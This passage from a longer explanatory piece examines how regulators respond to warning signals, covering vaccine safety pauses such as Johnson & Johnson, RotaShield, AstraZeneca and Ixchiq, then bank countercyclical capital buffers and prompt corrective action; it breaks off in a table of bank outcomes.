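The real calculation for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was less certain. Shimabukuro (2021) presented it to ACIP the day after the pause began, in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*. All six patients had clots in the veins that drain the brain, which normally occur in an estimated 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 people a year. Women aged 20 to 50 had received about 1.4 million doses, so between 0.39 and 1.58 cases were expected. Six or more would occur by chance about 4 times in a million at the lower figure and 6 times in a thousand at the higher one.

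The choice of age group makes the result look stronger than it was. The patients were women aged 18 to 48, and analysts who pick a group after seeing the cases tend to find an excess in it. For all 6.86 million doses, the same background rates give 1.9 to 7.7 expected clots, so six clots would not necessarily be surprising.

But all six women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. People with clots of this kind do not usually have low platelets, and doctors in Europe had just described the same combination after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. No reports of the combination had followed 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The background rates included clots without low platelets, so they were higher than the expected rate of the combination.

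### Checking the data every week

The CDC also monitors vaccines through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health organisations that share data from medical records. Analysts check the figures for new vaccines about once a week, and repeated checks raise the chance of a false signal. If a single check has a 5% chance of a false signal, 20 evenly spaced checks of the same growing set of data have about a 25% chance of producing at least one. Monitoring a dozen illnesses at once increases the chance further.

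Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. A common one is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011. It measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no added risk. If analysts expected *μ* cases and observed *c*, the likelihood that the vaccine multiplies the risk by *r*, divided by the likelihood that it has no effect, is:

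*e^((1 − r)μ) × r^c*

Older sequential tests required analysts to choose *r* in advance. MaxSPRT uses the value that fits the data best, which is *c/μ* whenever there are more cases than expected. Taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

*LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)*

If there are no more cases than expected, the LLR is zero. Analysts record a signal when it reaches a critical value, which they calculate beforehand so that the chance of a false signal over the whole monitoring period stays at, say, 5%. This value is typically between 3 and 4. For an illness with 0.5 expected cases, the results are:

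| Cases observed | Chance of at least this many, in a single check | LLR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.0014% | 9.4 |

An ordinary 5% test would give a signal at three cases, but MaxSPRT with a critical value of 3.5 would not give one until the fourth. The log-likelihood ratio for Shimabukuro's figures is nearly 11 at the lowest background rate and 3.6 at the highest, both above that critical value.

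The warning about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects spontaneous reports from the whole country. The Datalink did not detect the problem because its members had given only about 113,000 doses. At the rate of 0.87 reported cases per million doses, about 0.1 cases would be expected from that many doses, and no recipient had developed the condition in the risk period.

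### RotaShield: a correct warning from fewer cases than expected

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, on 31 August 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison group had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it led ACIP to ask for monitoring of intussusception specifically.

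VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports after any other vaccine (Iskander, Haber, Murphy and colleagues, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, 2004). The CDC alerted ACIP on 17 June and recommended suspending RotaShield on 16 July, after 15 reports and an estimated 1.5 million doses.

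The number of reported cases alone would not have supported the decision. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (Ehresman, Lynfield, Danila and colleagues, 1999) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception by chance in the week after a dose, and VAERS had received reports of only 11. But doctors had probably failed to report many cases, and 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, most within a week.

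Two small studies suggested that vaccination raised the risk. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was almost six times the usual rate in New York. Among patients of Kaiser Permanente in northern California, recently vaccinated infants had 5.7 times the risk of unvaccinated ones, although the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Ehresman and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive. But postponing vaccination would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then.

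Those data confirmed the risk. A study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it found that the first dose raised the risk 37-fold three to seven days later. A study of 463,277 children found a 30-fold increase. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. Its manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October 1999, and ACIP withdrew its recommendation the same month.

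### AstraZeneca: suspended and resumed within a week

The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021. On 7 March Austria suspended one batch after a woman died with a clotting disorder and another fell ill. Denmark suspended all use of the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France and Italy followed on 15 March. Germany had counted seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million people vaccinated, when about one would have been expected.

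The European Medicines Agency completed a first review on 18 March. Among people under 50, it counted 12 cases of these clots within two weeks of vaccination, against 1.35 expected. It could not rule out a link but concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Despite the strong signal, Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day because Covid-19 was a greater danger to most recipients.

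On 7 April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect. By then Germany had limited routine use to people aged 60 and over, who were at higher risk from Covid-19. Denmark, which had the epidemic under control and other vaccines available, permanently stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine on 14 April.

### Johnson & Johnson: a ten-day pause and a later restriction

The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for emergency use on 27 February 2021, and VAERS received the six reports between 19 March and 12 April. One of the women had died. The CDC and FDA recommended the pause on 13 April. Schuchat and Marks (2021) explained in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors needed to learn to recognise the condition, partly because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make it worse.

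The pause gave doctors and analysts time to find more cases. By 21 April there were 15 cases among 7.98 million doses, all in women, three of whom had died. The rate was 7 per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million among older women.

ACIP compared these risks with the danger of leaving people unvaccinated. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports its estimates. Resuming vaccination for all adults at half the earlier pace would, over six months, prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from Covid-19 and cause about 26 cases of the clotting condition. The balance was closest for women under 50. In this group, a million doses would prevent 6 deaths and 56 admissions to intensive care and cause 7 cases of the condition. On 23 April ACIP voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the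 agencies lifted the pause with a new warning. The four members who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

The estimates for individual women compared the vaccine with no vaccine. That made sense when doses were scarce, but less so once almost anyone could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. In December 2021 the CDC recommended those vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. On 5 May 2022 the FDA limited Johnson & Johnson's to adults who could not get or would not accept another. By then more than 18.7 million doses had been used, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, according to NHPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022).

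*CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) attributed the restriction to the seriousness of the condition and the availability of safer alternatives. The reported rate had also risen, from 1.9 cases per million doses at the end of the pause to 3.2. It found no sign that educating doctors had made the condition less deadly. The share of patients who died did not fall after the pause, and none of those who died had received intravenous heparin.

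### Ixchiq: suspended 16 days after a pause ended

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease that causes fever and often long-lasting joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus, which can itself cause a similar illness. In trials, 1.6% of recipients had a severe reaction of this kind and two were hospitalized. The FDA approved Ixchiq on 9 November 2023 based on the antibody response it produced, before any trial had shown that it prevented disease.

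VAERS received a US report of a serious adverse event in June 2024 and had six such reports by the end of the year. Several more followed in 2025 from La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, where older people received the vaccine during a large outbreak. The European Medicines Agency restricted its use in people aged 65 and over on 7 May 2025. Two days later, the FDA (2025) and CDC recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over, citing 17 serious cases and two deaths after about 80,000 doses had been distributed.

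The European agency lifted its age limit in July but advised using the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant. On 6 August the FDA lifted the pause and added stronger warnings to the label, including advice that most US travellers did not need the vaccine.

On 22 August the FDA (2025) suspended Ixchiq's licence for everyone, with immediate effect. Vinay Prasad, head of the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, gave the reasons in the memorandum *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. A new search of VAERS on 15 August had found four more serious cases, bringing the total to 32, including three deaths. Three of the new patients were 70 or older, and the fourth was a 55-year-old man with symptoms consistent with meningitis or encephalitis, dangerous inflammations in and around the brain. Prasad took the younger man's case as further evidence that the danger was not confined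 to older people.

Five of the 32 patients, including one who died, had tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus. This is unusually direct evidence that a vaccine caused an illness. But the four new reports did not include those results, and the FDA already knew of six serious cases in people under 65. The agency had also changed the head of its vaccine centre since early August. A new judgement about the evidence therefore contributed at least as much to the reversal as the evidence did.

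FDA analysts had estimated the vaccine's effects on travellers vaccinated before a six-month stay in an area with an outbreak like La Réunion's. Per 100,000 doses given to people aged 12 to 64, it would prevent 41 hospital admissions and cause 485 serious adverse events. In people aged 65 and over, it would prevent 220 admissions and cause 250 serious adverse events.

Those estimates of harm are much higher than the rates of reported cases in the same memorandum, which work out at about 21 per 100,000 doses for people under 65 and 136 for older people. At the reported rates, vaccination before a six-month stay would prevent more hospital admissions than it would cause serious events in both age groups. The true rates are probably higher because some cases go unreported, and the conclusion for long stays depends heavily on how much higher. For stays of four weeks or less, the harms exceeded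 the benefits even at the reported rates.

In January, the manufacturer, Valneva (2026), announced that it was giving up its US licence for Ixchiq, after the FDA put any further trials on hold over a new serious case abroad. The FDA revoked the licence on 29 January. In October, Valneva (2026) announced that the United Kingdom had also revoked its licence after reviewing existing safety data. The company disagreed but did not appeal, because it sold little of the vaccine there. Ixchiq remains authorised in the European Union, Canada and Brazil. A pilot programme in Brazil has vaccinated more than 61,000 people without finding a new safety problem, according to the company.

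### How quickly the agencies acted

In the table, the detection delay runs from approval to the first report, and the decision delay runs from that report to the suspension. For AstraZeneca, the table uses Austria's suspension of a batch in place of the first report. One report is rarely enough to form a signal, so the decision delays are upper limits.

| Vaccine | Detection delay | Decision delay | Evidence at suspension | What happened next |
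|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, US | 109 days | 210 days | 15 cases, about 1.5 million doses | Withdrawn after three months |
| AstraZeneca, Germany | 37 days | 8 days | 7 cases, 1.6 million people | Resumed after four days, later limited by age |
| Johnson & Johnson, US | 20 days | 25 days | 6 cases, 6.86 million doses | Resumed after ten days, restricted in 2022 |
| Ixchiq, US | 230 days | 422 days | 32 serious cases, about 51,000 doses | Licence revoked in 2026 |

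Only the Covid-19 vaccines went from first report to suspension within days or weeks. Millions of people received them in a short time, so even a very rare reaction soon produced several cases. The suspensions of RotaShield and Ixchiq were quick only in their last stage, after reports had built up for months. All four suspensions took effect almost immediately because clinics only had to stop giving the vaccine.

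### What a pause costs

A pause leaves some people unprotected while it lasts and may put others off vaccination altogether. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% within a week. The effect on vaccination in general was less clear. In one poll, 40% of respondents were more likely to get a Covid-19 vaccine than a month earlier, while in another, about half of unvaccinated respondents were less likely to get one of any brand.

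Confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine also fell after the European suspensions. In a YouGov poll published on 22 March 2021, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people considered it unsafe, but confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had changed little. The loss of confidence mattered most where people had no other vaccine. Many US health departments had been saving Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine for people who were homeless or could not leave home, because it was hard to reach them for a second dose.

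Vaccinations in the United States began to fall around the time of the April pause. Demand would probably have fallen anyway, because most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose, but some commentators blamed the agencies. A large online survey by King and colleagues found that the share of US adults who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines fell from about 25% in January 2021 to 17% in May. This counts against a large and lasting loss of confidence, although hesitancy might have fallen further without the pause.

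Defenders of visible pauses argue that people trust a safety system more when they can see it respond. Experiments in Denmark and the United States, published by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues in 2021, partly support this. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made participants less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities, while vague reassurance reduced trust without making participants more willing to be vaccinated. Denmark stopped using both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, yet more than 80% of people aged 12 and over were fully vaccinated by September 2021. Public trust in Denmark was already high, so other countries might not get the same result.

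Withdrawing RotaShield may have done much more harm outside the United States. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year, but about 600,000 children worldwide. With roughly 130 million births a year, that was about 46 deaths for every 10,000 children born, compared with about 0.1 in the United States. If RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 23 lives for every 10,000 children vaccinated and caused one or two cases of intussusception. Some of those cases would have been fatal where surgery was unavailable, but the vaccine would still have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

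CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the decision might not suit countries with more severe rotavirus disease. Supporters of continued use argued that withholding the vaccine there would cause many more deaths than it prevented. Others pointed out that nobody had shown how well RotaShield would work in the poorest countries, and governments there were reluctant to give children a vaccine that the United States had rejected as unsafe.

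No country took it up. Its two main successors reached the market from 2004 onwards, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each, and the World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination for all countries only in 2009. Later monitoring found that these vaccines also cause intussusception, though less often than RotaShield. Health agencies have kept recommending them because they prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

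## Did warning indicators for bank lending lead regulators to act?

Drug and vaccine agencies respond to injuries that have already happened, but bank regulators can try to act earlier because unusually fast growth in lending often comes several years before a banking crisis. Since 2010 they have had an agreed indicator of excessive lending, with numerical thresholds and an accompanying restriction called the countercyclical capital buffer. By 2019 only a quarter of the countries that had set up such a buffer had used it, and many have since decided to raise it without waiting for a signal.

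A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with little capital can fail after modest loan losses, or stop lending to avoid failing. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators set international standards, wrote stricter capital rules known as Basel III. One rule makes banks hold extra capital when credit grows too fast and lets them use it in a crisis.

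Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily. At a rate of 1%, a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra £2 billion of capital. A bank that falls short must limit its dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses. The main aim is to keep banks lending through a crisis. A higher buffer may also slow a boom by making loans more expensive, but the committee treated that as a side benefit.

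### From lending figures to a buffer

The authority first adds up what households and non-financial companies owe and divides the total by the country's yearly output (GDP). It then estimates the long-term trend of this ratio and subtracts it:

*ratio = credit / GDP × 100*

*gap = ratio − trend*

The trend comes from a standard statistical tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If *y* is the ratio in each quarter, the filter finds the trend values *τ* that minimise:

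*Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ × Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²*

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends, so a larger *λ* produces a smoother line. Economists usually set *λ* to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle, but the Basel Committee chose 400,000. This assumes that financial cycles last four times as long as business cycles. The usual rule multiplies *λ* by the fourth power of the ratio of the cycle lengths, and 1,600 × 4⁴ is 409,600. The filter is one-sided, meaning the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because an authority deciding in 2006 could not have known what would happen to lending in 2008.

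The last step converts the gap into a suggested buffer, the buffer guide. The guide is zero for gaps up to 2 percentage points and 2.5% for gaps of 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

*buffer guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8*

A gap of 6 gives 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. The Basel Committee illustrated the method with British data from before and during the crisis:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
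|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The trigger is discretionary. Authorities should calculate and publish the guide and explain their decisions, but they may set the buffer above or below it. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase to give them time to raise the capital, while a cut takes effect immediately.

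Even if the British authorities had followed the guide without delay, the notice period meant that the full 2.5% buffer would have come into force only in the third quarter of 2007, just as the crisis began. A buffer of that size would still have been too small. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites a Bank of England analysis that found British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting loans.

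### How well the gap predicted crises

The main evidence for the gap comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks that also hosts the Basel Committee. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, studied 49 banking crises in 36 countries and compared the gap with indicators such as GDP growth, house prices, share prices and bank profits. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis began within the next three years. There was enough data to test the gap on 36 crises:

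| Threshold for the gap | Crises with a signal beforehand | Quarters with a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% |

The last column gives the share of quarters in which the gap was above the threshold but no crisis followed within three years. Crises occurred about once every 20 to 25 years in these countries. A 25-year period with one crisis has 80 quarters outside the three years before the crisis and the two years after it. The gap would have been above 2 in about 30 of those quarters and above 10 in about 9.

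Among the indicators that predicted at least two-thirds of the crises, the gap gave the fewest false signals relative to the number of crises predicted. It typically started to rise three or four years before a crisis. Some of the false signals were still useful, because they came slightly more than three years before a crisis or preceded serious trouble that never became a full crisis. However, the researchers tested the thresholds on crises that had already happened, so the gap may predict future ones less well.

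The gap is much less useful for deciding when to release the buffer. Drehmann and colleagues found that it usually stays high for a year or two after a crisis begins. This happens because companies draw on credit lines that banks have already promised them, and because falling GDP raises the ratio of credit to GDP even if lending has stopped growing. In Britain the gap rose from 14 to nearly 24 points in the first 18 months of the crisis. An authority that followed the guide would have kept the full buffer in place when banks most needed to use it.

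Market prices react faster but give many false signals. The extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rose above 2 percentage points in three of the four crises for which there was data. It also rose above that level in Canada and Australia in 2007, although neither had a banking crisis. Drehmann and colleagues concluded that deciding to release the buffer would need even more judgement than deciding to build it up.

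### Where the gap goes wrong

A long boom raises the trend. In the third quarter of 2005, British credit stood at 130.5% of GDP, 4.4 points above the trend. By mid-2009 the trend had reached 149.7%, so the same level of credit would have been 19 points below it. Lending could then have grown by about 21% of GDP before the buffer guide rose above zero, unless the trend came down first. After a severe crisis, the guide can therefore stay at zero for years while a new boom develops.

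The gap was also a poor indicator in some countries. It averaged −11 points in Germany in the year before its 2007 crisis and −6 in Japan in the year before its 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee classed both as international crises, in which banks got into trouble mainly through their business abroad. The rules partly address this by applying each country's buffer to foreign banks that lend there. If the United Kingdom sets a buffer of 2%, a German bank must apply that rate to its British loans.

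Fixed thresholds also treat countries with small and large banking systems differently. A gap of 10 points means credit is 25% above its trend if the trend is 40% of GDP, but only about 6% above it if the trend is 160%.

A correct signal can come too late. The Basel Committee wanted the gap to exceed 2 at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get notice before a buffer takes effect. In Switzerland, where the crisis began in late 2007, the gap exceeded 2 only in the final year before it and never went above 3.1. A buffer announced then would have been about 0.3% at most, and with a full year's notice it would have taken effect after the crisis had started.

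### Which countries raised the buffer

In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) examined 55 countries and territories that had rules for using the buffer. Hong Kong, Norway and Sweden were the first to use it, in 2015. By 2019, 14 were using it, six of them at rates above 1%.

These are the dates and rates for five of the early users. They cut their buffers within weeks of each other when the Covid-19 pandemic reached them:

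| | First increase announced | In force | Rate before the pandemic | Rate after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | December 2013 | June 2015 | 2.5% | 1% |
| Sweden | September 2014 | September 2015 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Hong Kong | January 2015 | January 2016 | 2% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | March 2016, cancelled in July | June 2018, after a second announcement | 1% | 0 |
| Ireland | July 2018 | July 2019 | 1% | 0 |

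The Bank of England announced its first buffer in March 2016, set at 0.5% from March 2017. In June the country voted to leave the European Union, and in July the Bank cancelled the increase because it feared that banks would cut lending. The year-long delay allowed the Bank to cancel the buffer before banks had to meet it. Germany similarly announced its first buffer in 2019 and cancelled it in March 2020.

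The United States has never raised its buffer. The Federal Reserve's 2016 policy was to raise it when risks to the financial system were meaningfully above normal. In March 2019 its board voted 4 to 1 to leave the rate at zero. In S&P Global's *At the Fed, increasing talk of activating countercyclical capital buffer*, the analyst Karen Petrou objects that raising the buffer might push more mortgages to non-bank lenders, which provide much of American lending. She also says that raising it could alarm the markets because the Federal Reserve had set such a demanding test. A high threshold can therefore make regulators more reluctant to act, even after they think it has been crossed.

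### Did regulators ignore the signal?

A buffer rate of zero does not prove that a regulator ignored a warning. Edge and Liang counted the countries that used the buffer, but not how often the guide had indicated one. In the United States, the credit-to-GDP gap was below zero for most of the 2010s, so the guide did not indicate a buffer. The gap was also well below zero in the United Kingdom when the Bank of England announced its first increase, which it based on other evidence.

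Some regulators clearly did not act. In early 2016 the gap was about 30 points in China and 12 in Canada, both high enough for the maximum buffer, but neither country had one. Canada announced a separate releasable buffer for its largest banks in 2018.

Regulators seem to have paid more attention to simpler measures of lending than to the official indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that countries were substantially more likely to raise the buffer when credit was growing quickly, while the gap had no significant effect.

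Raising the buffer is also politically difficult. Borrowers, banks and politicians all benefit from a boom, and higher capital requirements have immediate costs. If the buffer later prevents a crisis or makes it milder, few people will notice. European authorities call the resulting tendency to wait "inaction bias".

### How the decision-making body affected the outcome

After the financial crisis, many governments set up financial stability committees that brought together central banks, bank regulators and finance ministries. In the 58 countries that Edge and Liang examined, the number of these committees rose from 12 before the crisis to 47 in 2017. Only 13 of them had a legal basis, a designated chair, a voting procedure and some power to act. In most of the 13, that power was to recommend a measure to a regulator, which then had to comply or explain its refusal.

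Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, and they responded more to credit growth. Committees with four or more member agencies were less likely to use the buffer than a single agency, probably because more agencies had to agree.

Use of the buffer also depended on who set its rate or advised on it. The probability of using the buffer was 45% to 50% where a committee or finance ministry set the rate or a committee formally advised on it, about three times the probability where an existing bank regulator set the rate. Edge and Liang suggest that bank regulators were used to assessing the safety of individual banks, while a new body had to develop its own method for assessing the whole system.

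These results are only suggestive. Only 14 countries had used the buffer, and a committee or government set the rate directly in just six of the countries studied. Countries that suffered badly in the crisis may also have been more willing to create a strong committee and to impose a buffer. The differences remained after Edge and Liang allowed for the severity of each country's bank losses, but a country's willingness to act is hard to measure.

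A comparison with another Basel III rule supports this explanation. Very large banks must hold a permanent capital surcharge, which authorities calculate largely from fixed criteria. The strength of the committee made no detectable difference to the size of these surcharges, but it mattered for the countercyclical buffer, where officials had to interpret the evidence and decide repeatedly whether to act. American regulators must by law intervene when an individual bank's capital falls below set levels, but no similar law requires them to raise this buffer.

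Earlier work by Edge and Liang suggests that governments designing the committees gave relatively little weight to whether they could act and much more to political considerations, such as a prominent role for the finance ministry.

### Too little to release in March 2020

The signal-based system had built up little capital before the pandemic. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, report in *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025) that countercyclical buffers across the EU amounted to only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019. All capital buffers together came to 4%, but authorities could not immediately release most of that capital.

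At the start of the pandemic, relief measures freed about €140 billion of bank capital in the euro area, including €12 billion from countercyclical buffers. It is hard to tell how much those releases helped, because governments guaranteed loans and central banks provided cheap funding at the same time.

Better monitoring of credit could not have solved this problem, because the shock came from a virus and no measure of lending would have predicted it. The two British cuts, in 2016 and 2020, both followed events unrelated to a credit boom.

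### Building the buffer before any signal

Many authorities have responded by adopting a "positive neutral" buffer. They set a rate above zero when risks are neither low nor high, raise it further if lending grows too fast, and release it in a crisis. The Bank of England pioneered the approach in 2016. Lithuania and Denmark followed in 2017, Ireland in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019, but most European countries that use it adopted it after the pandemic began. The Basel Committee endorsed it as a voluntary option in its 2022 *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*.

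By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (EEA) had some version of a neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer, according to the ECB/ESRB survey. Most had a target rate between 0.5% and 2%. Denmark and Norway had no fixed target but aimed to build up the buffer early and gradually. Outside the EEA, Australia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had also adopted neutral rates.

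The two most common reasons, each given by 17 countries, were the difficulty of identifying risks, partly because data arrive late, and the need to have the buffer in place in time. Fifteen countries wanted protection against a wider range of shocks, including pandemics, wars and natural disasters. Another advantage is that banks can build up a small buffer gradually from their profits, whereas a large increase late in a boom may force them to raise money from shareholders or lend less.

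Only two countries gave inaction bias as a reason, but it clearly influenced some decisions. Denmark changed its policy in 2017 partly because its original rules relied on credit indicators that might not rise until it was too late. Estonia's buffer stayed at zero from its introduction in 2016 until December 2022, when the central bank's neutral rate of 1% took effect. For more than ten years, debt there had not persistently outgrown the economy, but the central bank thought a small, open economy with large property loans still needed protection.

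Under the original system, banks had no buffer unless officials justified imposing one. With a neutral rate, banks already have some protection if officials miss a warning signal or disagree about it. Monitoring still affects how far the buffer rises above that rate and when authorities release it.

### The case against a neutral buffer

The main drawback of a neutral rate is that banks must hold the extra capital in ordinary years as well as before crises. They may pass the cost on to borrowers or lend less, which could slow economic growth. In warning-system terms, a neutral rate reduces misses by accepting something like a small, permanent false alarm. Supporters say the cost is low if authorities introduce the rate while banks are profitable and have capital to spare. Evidence on the cost is still limited. Seventeen countries told the ECB/ESRB that they had compared costs and benefits,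 but only seven had used a quantitative model.

A neutral rate does not always increase total capital. The Dutch central bank cut a separate buffer for the three largest banks during the pandemic and later replaced it with a countercyclical buffer of 2%. Most European authorities also expect the buffer to reach the same peak in a boom as under the old approach, but earlier and in smaller steps.

Seven countries considered alternatives such as the EU's systemic risk buffer more suitable than a neutral countercyclical buffer. Countries can use the systemic risk buffer against almost any threat to the financial system that other rules do not cover. Italy chose it to build up capital against unexpected shocks.

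Another group of seven countries in the survey saw legal uncertainty as an obstacle, because EU law links the countercyclical buffer to growing risks and excessive credit. Spain dealt with this by describing its 1% rate as a response to a "standard", or moderate, level of risk rather than as neutral. Hong Kong amended its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a condition for raising the buffer. If a law permits a restriction only after a particular signal, regulators who lose confidence in that signal may be unable to take precautions.

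Releasing a buffer also does not guarantee that banks will lend. They may hold on to the capital if they expect the authority to require it again soon, so authorities in several countries now announce in advance how they plan to rebuild the buffer after a crisis.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Countries continued to adopt the neutral buffer after the European survey. Spain scheduled its 1% rate for October 2026, and Poland planned to reach 2% in September 2026, after a first step of 1% a year earlier. Authorities also still raise the buffer in response to warning signals. In June 2026 the Czech central bank raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices, according to RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*.

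Most of the European authorities surveyed would welcome a change in EU law that let them use the buffer earlier, in particular by giving the credit-to-GDP gap a less prominent role. The ECB first proposed a broader reform in December 2025. It would merge the countercyclical and systemic risk buffers into one releasable buffer, and combine the remaining buffers into another that authorities could not release, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes Eurosystem response to the EU Commission's targeted consultation* (2026). This would largely settle the argument over which instrument to use, but officials would still have to decide how much capital banks should hold before a warning appears. The European Commission postponed its own plans for the banking sector until the second half of 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones presentation of proposals for simplifying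 banking prudential rules* (2025) reported.

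## Does fixing the trigger in advance make regulators act?

The countercyclical buffer left the decision to officials, and many of them waited. For individual banks, the United States has had an automatic trigger since 1991. The rule, called prompt corrective action, requires regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls and generally to close it when the capital is nearly gone. More than 90% of the banks that failed in the crisis after 2007 had first crossed one of the rule's thresholds. By then most could no longer be saved, and every one of those failures cost the government's deposit insurance fund money.

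### Why Congress limited the choice to wait

Congress wrote the rule after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers and became insolvent. Regulators let many stay open, hoping they would recover. Their owners had little left to lose and good reason to gamble, because the government insured the deposits.

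The thrift and banking failures of that decade cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had already criticized the regulators' habits after sampling 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators could choose among many enforcement measures but preferred to work informally with bank managers. In about half of the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage.

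The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories. The table shows two of the capital measures as they stood in 2011:

| Category | Capital as % of risk-weighted assets | Capital as % of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 | Below 4 | Bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
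| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 | Below 3 | Regulators can, for example, make the bank replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | 2 or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators generally must close the bank within 90 days |

A bank drops a category if it fails any one measure. If its capital is 9% of risk-weighted assets but only 3.5% of total assets, it is undercapitalized. Regulators also kept the discretion to downgrade a bank they find to be in an unsafe condition, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard.

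Closing a bank while it still has some capital should protect the insurance fund. A bank with assets of $1,000 million and capital of 2% owes $980 million, so selling the assets at their stated value would repay everyone.

### How the rule performed after 2007

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010:

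| Position at the end of the period | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
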